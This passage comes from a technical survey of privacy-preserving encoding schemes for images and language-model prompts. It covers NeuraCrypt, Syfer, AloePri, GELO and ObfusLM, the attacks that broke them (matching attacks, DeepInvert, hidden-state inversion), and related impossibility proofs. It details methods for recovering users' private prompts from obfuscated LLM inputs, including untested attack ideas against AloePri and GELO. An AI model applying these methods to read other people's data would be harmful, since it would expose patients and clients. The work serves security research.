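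| First attempt to match the whole collection | about 2% of X-rays |
| Matching after putting the patches back in order | about 50% |
| Final matching | 100% |

The patch comparison used simple statistics of a patch's numbers, such as their average and spread. These are related to the same statistics of the encoded patch, whatever the secret weights are. For example, multiplying a patch by a matrix of random weights produces numbers whose typical size is proportional to the patch's length as a vector, so bright patches give larger numbers than dark ones. The attackers trained their networks on encoders they generated themselves, and the trained networks also worked on the hospital's encoder.

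To compare a whole X-ray with an encoding, they searched for the best way to pair up the 256 patches of each and averaged the similarity across the pairs. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single patches, which raises the accuracy to 98%.

But each X-ray has one correct encoding and 14,642 wrong ones. If the comparison accepts 2% of the wrong ones, nearly 300 remain as candidates alongside the correct one, which is why the first attempt matched only about 2% of the X-rays correctly. Random matching would get one X-ray right on average in the whole collection, so even 2% is a large improvement.

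Carlini and colleagues next used the position codes to rearrange the patches of every encoding into the same order as those of one reference encoding. They could do this because two encoded patches from the same place in different X-rays contain the same code, which makes them slightly more alike. They still did not know the reference's true order, but they now had one order to find instead of 14,643. They looked for the order that best fitted their matches. Only 2% of the matches were right, but this was enough because those few hundred all fitted the true order and the errors in the rest did not consistently favor any other.

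With the patches in order, the attackers could compare each patch directly with its true counterpart instead of searching for the best pairing, and about half the matches were then right. They used these matches to improve the order, recomputed the matches, and repeated both steps until they solved the challenge.

An attacker could also copy the secret network by training a new one on the matched pairs. The secret network has about 30 million weights, and each X-ray gives about half a million known outputs, so roughly 60 correct pairs contain enough information to determine it. Making the network deeper did not stop the matching attack, which also matched every image in a collection of 10,000 ordinary photos when the network had 15 layers.

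### The argument over the second challenge

Carlini and colleagues sent a draft to NeuraCrypt's designers, Yala and colleagues, and printed their reply. Yala and colleagues accepted that the attack had solved the first challenge, but called it a simplified stepping stone. They argued that an attacker who already has all the original X-rays has no reason to attack the encodings. They said that the second challenge represented the intended use, and that nobody had solved it.

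Carlini and colleagues replied that cryptographers expect a scheme to stay secure even when the attacker knows or chooses the possible messages, as in the distinguishing game. They added that real attackers can get some originals, since patients can ask for copies of their own scans. NeuraCrypt's designers had also accepted in their reply that an attacker might get a few. But a patient's scan helps an attacker copy the network only if the attacker can find that scan's encoding, and the published attack used the full set of originals to find the right encodings.

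The two sides also disagreed about what counts as solving the second challenge. Carlini and colleagues analyzed the challenge under the rule that an attacker wins only by predicting the encodings of new images. They described an absurd scheme that would pass under this rule, which publishes every original image with a long string of secret random bits attached. An attacker could see all the images but could not predict the bits for a new one. NeuraCrypt's designers replied that recovering the original images would also count as solving the challenge, and under that rule the scheme would fail.

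In 2021, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had no attack on the encodings alone, and that hospitals could safely use NeuraCrypt for the time being if they released nothing else. They still advised against it, because a hospital cannot take back a dataset once others have copied it, and someone might find an attack ten years later. The argument is strong in the case of X-rays, which remain sensitive for a patient's whole life.

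### Later schemes from the same group

NeuraCrypt's designers took the first challenge more seriously in their next scheme, *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that random networks alone do not give strong privacy on real images, so they added trained layers between the random ones. They trained these layers to defeat a network that had the original images and tried to match them to their encodings, as in the first challenge.

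Syfer's designers measured privacy by guesswork, the number of guesses an attacker needs to find a single correct pair of image and encoding. With 10,000 images, random guessing takes 9,999 guesses on average. Their attacker needed 8,411 against Syfer and only 1 against InstaHide. A scheme that exposes even one patient clearly scores badly on this measure, whereas an average over all patients could hide the exposure. Syfer's average score for diagnosis was 78%, compared with 84% for a similar model trained on the original X-rays and 86% for the best one. The designers also trained the attackers behind the 8,411 figure themselves, and a better attacker might need far fewer guesses.

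Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023), in *PEOPL*, returned to random networks like NeuraCrypt's and added a version for text. They ran a matching attack on their own image encoder and matched 89% of the images correctly. They could then train a close copy of the encoder from correct pairs. In response, they limited the scheme to data that does not overlap with anything the attacker has, so a hospital would have to remove any publicly available X-rays before encoding the rest.

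Esfahanizadeh and colleagues discussed the earlier attacks and mentioned no solution to the second challenge, so it may still have been open in 2023. Even so, they wrote that nobody should use the scheme on sensitive data yet.

### What applies to private inference

By default, InstaHide encoded the images a user wanted classified as well as the training images, and averaged the predictions for about ten encodings of each. A server that received all ten could try to group them and recover the image, though it would have far fewer encodings to work with than the attackers had in the challenge. Carlini and colleagues thought similar attacks would probably also defeat DataMix, a private inference scheme that blends images, but they did not test this. A model trained on NeuraCrypt encodings also needs encoded inputs, but the hospital can run it on its own computers, so new encodings do not have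 to leave the hospital.

CSPS draws a new secret for every query and never sends it to the server. This rules out the last part of the NeuraCrypt attack, in which thousands of encodings all helped to reveal one secret network. It does not rule out linking encodings, since InstaHide also used new random choices every time. The attackers linked its encodings through something the random choices did not hide, and CSPS leaves such a trace too:

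| | InstaHide | NeuraCrypt | CSPS with HRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | New for each encoding | One for the whole dataset | New for each encoding |
| What gives the encoding away | Absolute values | Patch statistics | Fourier magnitudes |
| What further encodings add | New blends of the same image | More evidence about the same network | Nothing new about the same image |

CSPS with HRR does badly by the standard of the first NeuraCrypt challenge. An attacker who has the original photos can match them to the encodings by comparing Fourier magnitudes, so the guesswork is about 1, as it is for InstaHide.

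InstaHide's attackers could reconstruct a private image because each encoding of it gave them a new equation. But ten HRR encodings of one photo reveal no more about it than one does, so grouping them does not help the server. The server also has no published labels from which to read blending weights. Grouping does help with MAP-C, and MAP-B and HLB use sign masks much like InstaHide's without even blending the images.

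A server can learn more from a weak signal if a client sends different photos of the same thing. For example, a patient may photograph a mole every week. Each photo has its own magnitudes, so a network's guesses of the diagnosis from the encodings are partly independent. If the server can tell from the account that the photos come from one patient, it can combine the guesses into one that may be much more accurate than any of them alone.

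## Obfuscated prompts for language models

A prompt is in one way easier to recover than a photo. A photo can contain almost any combination of pixel values, but a language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) that all come from a fixed public vocabulary. The vocabulary of RoBERTa, a model often used to classify text, has about 50,000 tokens. To recover a prompt, a server only has to identify the token at each position.

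### A three-token prompt

The model uses each token's ID number to look up the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers then turn the embeddings step by step into hidden states, one for each token. Each hidden state also contains information from other tokens in the prompt.

The simplest disguise, vocabulary permutation, gives every token a secret new ID. Here is a vocabulary of five tokens, with embeddings of only two numbers:

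| Token | Public ID | Embedding | Secret ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | 4 |
| it | 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 |
| benign | 3 | (−0.8, 0.5) | 5 |
| melanoma | 4 | (0.9, −0.4) | 3 |
| the | 5 | (−0.1, −0.6) | 2 |

For the prompt "is it melanoma", the client sends 4, 1, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4. The client also gives the server an embedding table with its rows in the new order, so that the server's model can still look up the right embeddings. Row 3 of this table contains the embedding of "melanoma", (0.9, −0.4).

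The number of ways to permute 50,000 tokens has more than 213,000 digits, but the server does not need to try them. It can search the public table for (0.9, −0.4), find those numbers next to "melanoma", and do the same for every other row. This takes at most 2.5 billion comparisons, which is little work for a modern computer. Changing the numbers slightly adds little protection, because the server can look for the nearest public embedding instead.

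Designers therefore combine permutation with other techniques or replace it. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, sort nine defences by technique (this Huang is not the one who designed InstaHide):

| Technique | What the client does | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Gives each token a secret ID | SentinelLMs, ObfusLM |
| Clustering or mixing | Blends the embeddings of several tokens | DataMix, TextObfuscator, ObfusLM |
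| Substitution | Randomly replaces tokens with similar ones | Santext, Custext |
| Noise | Adds random numbers to embeddings or hidden states | TextObfuscator, DPNR, CAPE, DP-Forward |

A client can also multiply the embeddings by a secret matrix. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), the matrix is a rotation, and the client rotates the model's weights to match. A quarter turn, for example, changes (0.9, −0.4) into (0.4, 0.9), which is not in the public table. The correct token was among the ten nearest public embeddings over 35% of the time without the rotation and at most 1.3% of the time with it.

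However, a rotation preserves lengths. The five embeddings above all have different lengths, so an attacker could identify every token in this tiny vocabulary by length alone. Yukhimchuk and colleagues acknowledge that lengths, distances and repeated tokens remain visible. Their client also retrains the embedding table privately, which makes such matches less exact.

### Clusters in the hidden states

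A client can also run the model's first few layers itself and send the server hidden states instead of embeddings. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) found that these hidden states are not hard to read, even though each one depends on all the tokens up to that point. They compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the hidden states for "dog" and "cat" were very different, but those for the later words were almost the same in both sentences. Hidden states therefore cluster by token, and earlier tokens only shift them slightly within a cluster.

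In their attack, several computers share the work of running a model, and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker sees the hidden states of other people's prompts and can send prompts of its own, which gives it examples with known tokens. Luo and colleagues tested three versions:

- With unlimited queries and text similar to the victims', the attacker trains a classifier to name the token from a single hidden state. It recovers over 90% of tokens.
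- With unlimited queries but a different kind of text, some tokens never appear in the training examples. In one test on GPT-2, this cut accuracy from 98% to 61%. The attacker can put the missing tokens after random sequences of other tokens and train on those as well, which brings accuracy back above 90%.
- With few queries and no text, the attacker may have only one example of each token. It labels the hidden states it is most sure of, trains a classifier on them, and uses a language model to fill the gaps. It usually recovers more than half the tokens.

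These hidden states were not obfuscated, so the results show only that keeping a few layers on the client is not a defence by itself. But an obfuscation method that leaves the clusters separate may have the same weakness. *Hidden No More* (Thomas et al., 2025) reports that its own attack on hidden states still works against several defences that use permutation or noise.

### AloePri

AloePri changes the model along with the prompt. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, designed it for companies that want to run an open model on a rented server. The client prepares the model once:

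1. It draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary and reorders the embedding table and the output layer to match.
2. It adds noise to both. By default, the noise in the embedding table has the same standard deviation as the weights themselves.
3. It multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret key matrices that cancel in pairs.

For example, let *x* be a hidden state and *W* the weights that the model applies to it next. The server receives *xP* and *QW*, where *P* and *Q* are key matrices whose product *PQ* is the identity matrix. Their product is *xPQW* = *xW*, so the server gets the correct result without having *x* or *W* in readable form. The non-linear steps work on each number separately, so a general matrix applied before one of these steps cannot be undone after it. For these steps, the client can only shuffle and rescale the numbers.

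After this preparation, the client only has to replace each token in the prompt with its secret counterpart, send the resulting nonsense text, and translate the nonsense answer back. The server can run standard software at nearly full speed. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5%.

Lin and colleagues assume the attacker is a server that runs the model correctly, knows the method, and sees the transformed weights and the disguised prompts and answers. They consider three attacks: comparing the transformed weights with the public ones, training a network to read hidden states, and comparing how often each token occurs.

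The most successful attack in the paper compares weights. If a client had only reordered the rows and columns of a table, an attacker could sort the numbers within each row and match the sorted rows to the public ones. The noise and key matrices should prevent this, but the attack still recovered 4.8% of tokens on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 13.5% on Qwen2.5-14B and 25.1% on Qwen3-14B. The paper's headline figure of less than 5% applies to DeepSeek. On every model, the attack recovered less than 3% of names, addresses and other personal details. When the noise in the embedding table was halved, it recovered over 30% of tokens on Qwen2.5-14B.

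Lin and colleagues also tested the defence by adding its parts one at a time. With noise alone, an attacker recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden states and 87% from the attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others. Adding the key matrices cut recovery from the hidden states to 0.8% but had no effect on recovery from the attention scores. Shuffling parts of the attention layers then reduced both to zero. Without this last step, the design would have looked secure in a test on hidden states but still exposed most of the prompt through the attention scores.

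The AloePri paper claims "adjustable security for constrained attackers" and says that the method does not aim to stop worst-case attackers. It also proves a bound related to differential privacy for a version that first substitutes some tokens at random. In the distinguishing game, an attacker can beat the default version every time by choosing the prompts "no no" and "no yes", because the secret IDs match in the first prompt and differ in the second.

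The more practical problem is that the client uses the same permutation for all its prompts, which makes it a substitution cipher. Token frequencies revealed little in the tests. Even an attacker with other text from the client's own dataset had the right token among its top 100 guesses only 16.5% of the time. But if the skin clinic's app begins every prompt with the same instructions, and the server's operator finds out what they say, the operator learns the secret ID of every token in them and can read those tokens wherever they occur in patients' prompts. None of the three approaches that Lin and colleagues list includes an attacker with known text.

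### GELO

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes a data center with a few processors that have trusted hardware and many ordinary ones. The trusted processor runs most of the model but passes the large matrix multiplications in the attention layers to an ordinary processor. GELO obfuscates the data that leaves the trusted processor, using a new secret for every batch of tokens. The client still has to trust that processor's hardware.

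Let *H* be a matrix with one row for the hidden state of each token in the batch, and let *W* be the public weights. The trusted processor draws a random invertible matrix *A* and sends

*U* = *AH*

The ordinary processor returns *UW* = *AHW*, and multiplying by *A*<sup>−1</sup> gives *HW*, the result needed for inference. For example, if a batch has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and *A* replaces the two rows with their sum and difference, the ordinary processor receives (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 1).

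In the stated threat model, the attacker can read all the memory of the ordinary processor. The attacker knows the model and the protocol but not *A* or anything inside the trusted processor.

Rotations are easy to invert and cause little rounding error, but they are not the safest choice of *A*. If *A* is a rotation, then *U*<sup>T</sup>*U* = *H*<sup>T</sup>*H*, so the attacker can compute *H*<sup>T</sup>*H*, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. Belikov and Fedotov suggest either using a more general matrix or adding "shield" rows of large random numbers to the batch before mixing.

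One of several kinds of attack tested was blind source separation, a family of methods for pulling mixed signals apart. It worked well on some rows when the shields were weak. In batches of at least 256 tokens, the best-recovered 5% of rows had a similarity of about 0.97 or more to the true ones, where 1 is perfect. When shields made up 5% of the batch and were ten times as long as ordinary rows, this similarity fell below 0.28. Knowing some of the tokens in a batch did not help much to recover the others.

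A trained network did better at the easier task of identifying which texts had contributed to a batch. With the same strong shields, it gave about 50% of its probability to the correct texts, compared with 6% by chance. A server could use such a network to check whether someone had submitted a particular leaked document.

Another network tried to recover individual hidden states. With many short texts in a batch, it did hardly better than chance, even without shields. With four texts of 64 tokens each and moderate shields, it assigned 41% of its probability to the correct hidden states, compared with 6.5% by chance. Belikov and Fedotov conclude that most of the protection comes from mixing many texts, so a service with few users at once would be less protected.

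They call their argument "Not a cryptographic proof". They argue that infinitely many pairs of *A* and *H* produce the same *U*, and that other batches add no information because *A* is new each time. The first point has the same gap as the similar argument for CSPS, since some of those pairs fit real language far better than others. The second assumes that the hidden states in different batches are unrelated, which is not true of successive messages in one conversation.

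Their tests also leave out an attack. Multiplying by *A* replaces the rows of *H* with combinations of those rows, so any linear equation that holds for all the original rows also holds for the mixed ones. In the example, twice the first number plus the second equals the third in both hidden states, and also in the mixed rows (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 1). The attacker can find this equation from *U* alone. If it suspects that the batch contains a token with hidden state (1, 1, 1), it can rule this out because 2 + 1 is not 1.

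An attacker could use such checks to read a prompt one token at a time from the start. At each step, the attacker would run the public model on every possible next token, keep the ones whose hidden states satisfy the equations, and continue from there. Llama 2, the model in the tests, has about 32,000 tokens to try at each step. Shields do not prevent this, because the original rows still satisfy every equation that holds for the whole batch.

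The equations exist only if the batch has fewer rows than each hidden state has numbers (4,096 for the version of Llama 2 tested). Larger batches would stop the attack but increase GELO's overhead, which in a controlled benchmark was about 20% for 512 tokens, 33% for 4,096 and 50% for 8,192. A full prototype ran at less than a fifth of normal speed, mainly because of slow data transfer. Rounding errors might also hide the difference between a right and a wrong guess, particularly since Llama 2's hidden states vary mostly in about 123 directions. An experiment would be needed to show how well the attack works in practice.

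### Attacks on similar designs

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on AloePri or GELO. Both designs date from March 2026, and AloePri has no public code for outsiders to test. Researchers have broken several related schemes.

KV-Cloak protects the vectors that a server stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It multiplies each block of vectors by fixed secret matrices and shuffles the rows in a new random order each time. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, get around the shuffling with a prompt that repeats a single token. All the rows are then identical, so shuffling changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row. This leaves only 16 different encodings, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices.

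The attacker can then use the matrices to read other people's blocks. Yi and colleagues recovered all the tokens in 3,000 real prompts, though not their order within each block, which they estimated with a language model. Changing the secrets regularly stops an attacker from carrying the result over to other prompts. (Some cryptographic protocols also rely on the number of possible shuffles, and *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) challenges that reasoning.)

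Masks made with new random numbers are still insecure if they all follow the same hidden pattern. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes systems that save time by building every mask from a small fixed set of vectors. Each mask combines these vectors in new random proportions, but all the masks satisfy the same linear equations, which an attacker can use to separate them from the data. GELO avoids this by drawing an entirely new matrix *A* for each batch.

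AloePri is closer to the broken designs in that it keeps its secrets fixed. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a further weakness in schemes that hide a model's weights. Shuffling and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix never mixes them, so an attacker can still match each column to an original one. AloePri shuffles and rescales some of its columns but also multiplies the matrix by a key matrix from the other side, so an attacker would need to adapt the attack.

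### How DeepInvert works

DeepInvert, an attack published in August 2026, mainly targets ObfusLM, an earlier design by several of AloePri's authors. ObfusLM permutes the vocabulary, groups similar tokens into clusters and blends their embeddings. This moves each embedding far enough to defeat simple matching. In one example, the original embedding of "audience" was not among the five nearest to its obfuscated version.

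The attacker knows the design of the model and the defence but not the client's secrets. It first creates shadow data by obfuscating text with its own secrets. Because it knows the original tokens, it can train a network to recover them. InvBert, an earlier attack, did only this. Its network overfitted to the attacker's own obfuscated embeddings and often failed on the client's, which were made with different secrets. DeepInvert reduces this problem by using seven shadow copies of the defence, each with different secrets.

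DeepInvert's main innovation is to train on the client's obfuscated embeddings as well, although the attacker doesn't know which tokens they represent. It makes two copies of each prompt and blanks out a few positions in one and more in the other. The network's guesses for the two copies should agree, since the underlying text is the same. The consistency objective measures how far they disagree:

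*L* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> KL( *student*(*x*<sub>heavy</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *teacher*(*x*<sub>light</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub> )

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*<sub>light</sub> is the copy with fewer blanks, and *x*<sub>heavy</sub> is the copy with more. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The student is the network in training, and the teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's past versions, which keeps the target stable.

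For example, the teacher might give a token a 60% chance of being "audience" and a 30% chance of being "crowd". The student has to produce similar probabilities from fewer clues, so it learns to use the surrounding words. The formula compares only the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probabilities. This works because early in training the correct token is often among the top 100 guesses even when it is not the first.

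DeepInvert alternates between training for agreement and ordinary training on the shadow data, because a network trained for agreement alone could score perfectly by always giving the same answer.

On film reviews, DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of the tokens that ObfusLM had disguised, compared with 26.2% for InvBert, the best earlier attack. Many of its wrong guesses were close in meaning to the original words, as when "refreshingly serious" became "refreshingly grim" in one review. In a medical prompt, it changed a patient's major depressive disorder to a minor one but correctly named the drug, fluoxetine. The share of exact matches therefore understates how much the attack could reveal.

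The result depends on what the attacker has:

| Client's obfuscated prompts available for training | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 other prompts | 40.2% |
| 1,821 other prompts | 54.5% |
| 1,821 other prompts and the prompts under attack | 73.5% |

The last row is realistic for a server that stores prompts and decodes them later, because the server can train on those prompts before decoding them. For a prompt that arrives after training, 54.5% is the better estimate. When the attacker used Wikipedia instead of film reviews as shadow data, the 73.5% figure fell to 47.1%.

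### Results on the nine defences

Huang and colleagues tested six of the defences on RoBERTa, which had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The unprotected model was right 95.4% of the time. In the results below, ε controls the randomness in some of the defences, and a smaller ε means more randomness.

| Defence | Accuracy on the task | Tokens recovered, best earlier attack | Tokens recovered, DeepInvert |
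|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DataMix | 90.0% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| Santext (ε = 3) | 84.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Custext (ε = 3) | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| TextObfuscator (ε = 3) | 90.7% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 3) | 89.8% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 0.1) | 86.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

DeepInvert made the largest difference on ObfusLM. SentinelLMs had already failed completely, and Custext had failed almost completely. The DataMix result fits an earlier prediction by InstaHide's attackers that blending would not protect DataMix, although they were considering images.

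The substitution defences, Santext and Custext, leave many tokens unchanged. When Lin and colleagues tested Santext on another model, the server could read 63% of tokens without any attack. Where the client has replaced a token, an attacker can only guess the original from context, so DeepInvert had a smaller advantage over InvBert there.

The other three defences, DPNR, CAPE and DP-Forward, limit the size of the hidden states and then add noise. DeepInvert removes some of the noise before trying to recover the tokens. The noise is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of a hidden state, while most of the useful variation lies in far fewer. Keeping the 384 dimensions in which hidden states vary most removes half the noise energy and little of the signal.

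This helped against DPNR, which limits each number separately rather than the whole hidden state. DeepInvert recovered about 35% of the tokens DPNR protected at ε = 5, 78% at ε = 10 and 87% at ε = 15. CAPE and DP-Forward did better. At low values of ε, they prevented the attack from recovering most of the text and kept their accuracy on film reviews, but both scored zero on a task that requires labelling individual words as names of people or places.

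Even the result on film reviews may not hold in general. Lin and colleagues also tested DP-Forward on this task with a larger model, which reached 93.6% accuracy, but a trained attacker recovered 77% of the tokens. The two papers used different models and may have used different amounts of noise, so they do not directly contradict each other. A client would need to test the exact combination of model and noise it planned to use.

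### Usefulness and secrecy

Huang and colleagues explain their results as a conflict between usefulness and secrecy. A server's model can work with obfuscated hidden states only if they still distinguish tokens with different meanings, and an attacker can learn from the same differences. They found the conflict most severe when the model had to write text. These are their results for answers to medical exam questions, where quality is a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answers:

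| Defence | Model | Quality without defence | Quality with defence | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santext (ε = 3) | Llama3-8B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Santext (ε = 3) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96 | 0.51 | 73% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 1) | Llama3-8B | 0.80 | 0.47 | 80% |
| ObfusLM (ε = 1) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96 | 0.35 | 85% |
| DPNR (ε = 15) | Llama3-8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 95% |
| DPNR (ε = 15) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96 | 0.04 | 33% |
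| DP-Forward (ε = 15) | Llama3-8B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 8% |
| DP-Forward (ε = 15) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 8% |

No defence in the table both produced good answers and hid the prompt, and worse answers did not always mean better privacy. On Qwen3.5-27B, ObfusLM lost nearly two thirds of the answer quality and still let the attacker recover 85% of the tokens. The same DPNR noise setting barely affected one model and ruined the other, because hidden states differ in size between models.

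Huang and colleagues' results for CAPE and DP-Forward on film reviews are an exception to their conclusion that defences resist DeepInvert "only by destroying task utility", as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. A model judging a review needs a single yes-or-no answer and can combine faint evidence from every word, whereas an attacker trying to read the review has to choose among 50,000 tokens at each position. Some levels of noise therefore allow the model to judge the review but prevent the attacker from reading it. These defences do not hide the judgment, since the server computes it. In the skin clinic, they might conceal the wording of a patient's message while revealing the diagnosis.

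Data also need not be readable to be useful. Homomorphic encryption allows inference on data that stays encrypted, though it requires much more computation. The nine defences mostly disguise the data in ways that an ordinary model can tolerate or be trained to handle. AloePri instead transforms the weights to fit the disguised data, so the hidden states no longer have to resemble the originals. Huang and colleagues could not test it because its code was unavailable, so their results do not show whether this approach avoids the conflict.

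DeepInvert's failures are also weak evidence of security. When the noise is so strong that InvBert recovers very little, the teacher's guesses are unreliable too, and training on them can hurt the attack more than it helps. The low recovery rates for DP-Forward and CAPE come from these conditions, so an attack that doesn't depend on its own early guesses might recover more.

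## What can be proved about an encoding

The attacks on obfuscated prompts suggested that an encoding useful to an ordinary network is also useful to an attacker. For some schemes this is a theorem. If anyone who holds the encodings can learn to answer many different questions about the inputs, an attacker can win the distinguishing game. Weaker guarantees are still possible, mostly through added noise. They usually limit how accurately an attacker can reconstruct an input but don't stop the attacker from learning other things about it.

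### Encodings that support many tasks

Carlini and colleagues broke InstaHide and, in the same paper, proved limits on every scheme of its kind. They consider an encoder that anyone can run and a learning algorithm that trains on labeled encodings. In their version of the distinguishing game, both inputs must have the same label, as two photos of melanomas would, so an attacker who wins has learned something beyond the label.

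Suppose that the encodings support *m* yes-or-no tasks. For skin photos, the questions might include whether the mole is a melanoma, whether it has a smooth edge and whether hair covers it. The attacker can then proceed as follows:

1. Train one classifier for each task on encodings of the attacker's own labeled images.
2. Pick two images, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and write down the true answers to all *m* questions for *x*<sub>0</sub>.
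3. Run all the classifiers on the encoding that the client sends, and find the share of their answers that differ from the list for *x*<sub>0</sub>.
4. Answer "*x*<sub>0</sub>" if this share is below a threshold γ, and "*x*<sub>1</sub>" otherwise.

If the client encoded *x*<sub>0</sub>, the share of differing answers is on average the classifiers' error rate, ε. A quantity that is never negative and averages ε can reach γ at most ε/γ of the time, so the attacker is wrong at most that often. If the client encoded *x*<sub>1</sub>, the classifiers' answers have nothing to do with *x*<sub>0</sub>. The theorem requires a set of tasks so varied that a random image's answers differ from any fixed list on at least a share γ of the questions, with 99% probability. The attacker then wrongly answers "*x*<sub>0</sub>" at most 1% of the time, which gives

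advantage ≥ 0.99 − ε/γ

This is the advantage in its second definition, the difference between how often the attacker answers "*x*<sub>0</sub>" correctly and how often incorrectly. (The paper's formal definition is the success rate minus 50%, which can't exceed 0.5.) If every question splits the images evenly and the answers are independent, about 130 questions are enough for γ = 0.4. Even if each classifier's one-bit answer is wrong 10% of the time, the 130 answers together give the attacker an advantage of at least 0.74, so the attacker wins at least 87% of the rounds.

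An encoder built for a single task can avoid this attack. In the extreme case, it could replace each photo with the word "melanoma" or "harmless", which reveals nothing except the diagnosis. But the client would have to know the diagnosis already. Carlini and colleagues prove a general version of this point for a yes-or-no task with equally common answers. Let ε again be the error rate on encodings, and choose any τ between 0 and 1. Then at least one of the following is true:

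- An attacker can win the game with an average success rate of at least 50% + (50% − ε − τ).
- The scheme can serve as a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − τ.

For example, if a network classifies 80% of encodings correctly and τ = 5%, then either an attacker wins 75% of the rounds or the client could already diagnose moles with 95% accuracy. If the encodings of all melanomas look alike, the network has the same 80% chance of being right about each melanoma, so the client can encode one photo many times and take a majority vote, which will almost always be right. If the vote keeps failing for certain photos, their encodings must differ from those of other melanomas, and an attacker can use the network to tell them apart.

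Another of their theorems covers encoders that process a whole training set at once. If two training sets of *n* examples differ in one example, an attacker's success rate at telling them apart can exceed 50% by roughly 1/(3*n*). About 3*n* replacements, each of one example by another with the same label, can turn a dataset that trains a model to do one task into one that trains it to do the opposite. The trained model must change at some point, so at least one replacement is detectable. For 1,000 examples, the guaranteed gain over 50% is only 0.03 percentage points.

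### How a secret changes the problem

These theorems assume that a classifier can read the label from the encoding alone. In CSPS, the client needs the secret to read the answer, so the client's accuracy does not imply that the server could be accurate too. The theorems therefore do not rule out a secure scheme with this design, and homomorphic encryption provides examples of one.

But the argument works with any classifier that succeeds without the secret, including one the attacker trained. Alam and colleagues' attacker named the class of 43% of CIFAR-10 photos from their encodings. If attackers can learn enough other tasks in the same way, they can build the same fingerprint. CSPS escapes the theorem only if no such classifier works well, and nobody has proved that. (With HRR binding, an attacker wins the game anyway by comparing Fourier magnitudes.)

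NeuraCrypt also uses a secret, but the hospital uses the same one for its whole dataset. In their paper on NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues define two distinguishing games for encoders with a secret key. In the first, the attacker sees only the encoding of one of the two chosen images. In the second, the attacker can also request encodings of any other images under the same key. They note that their earlier attacks also work in the second game, because the attacker can train classifiers on the requested encodings. Requests would not help against CSPS, which draws a new secret each time.

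They also examine the ideal encoder of Yala and colleagues, which replaces each image with a random image of the same diagnosis. It is perfectly secure in both games. Write *c*(*x*) for the true diagnosis of image *x* and *E*(*x*, *k*) for its encoding with key *k*. The theorem applies to any encoder with two properties of the ideal one:

- If *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x*′), then *E*(*x*, *k*) and *E*(*x*′, *k*) have the same distribution when *k* is random.
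- *c*(*E*(*x*, *k*)) = *c*(*x*) for every image and key.

Anyone who can run such an encoder can build an almost perfect diagnostic test from only two labeled photos, provided that some algorithm can learn from the encodings at all. Encoding one melanoma under thousands of different keys produces the full variety of encoded melanomas, and encoding one harmless mole does the same for harmless moles. A network trained on these encodings can then diagnose a new photo by classifying many encodings of it and taking the majority vote. Building the encoder is therefore at least as hard as solving the medical problem.

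Yala and colleagues objected that this does not prove that neural networks cannot be used as encoders, and Carlini and colleagues replied that their theorem was that impossibility result. The theorem does show that the ideal is unattainable for any problem still worth training a network on, but it covers only encoders that make images of the same class exactly indistinguishable. It does not rule out a network that hides them imperfectly.

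In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) prove that a non-trivial transformation cannot have worst-case cryptographic security, even against attackers with limited computing power, if it preserves enough of the data for effective learning on encoded samples. They also prove that adding noise can give such transformations guarantees weaker than cryptographic security.

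### Differential privacy for a single photo

The strictest of the noise-based guarantees is differential privacy. When it protects each input separately, a randomized encoder *M* satisfies it with parameter ε if, for every two inputs *x* and *x*′ and every set *A* of possible encodings,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *A*]

This ε is unrelated to the error rate above. For a one-bit message, a client can achieve ε = 1 by sending the true bit 73% of the time and the opposite bit 27% of the time, because 73/27 is about e. The guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power who know everything except the random noise. It limits their success rate in the distinguishing game to e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. At ε = 0, the guarantee is equivalent to perfect secrecy.

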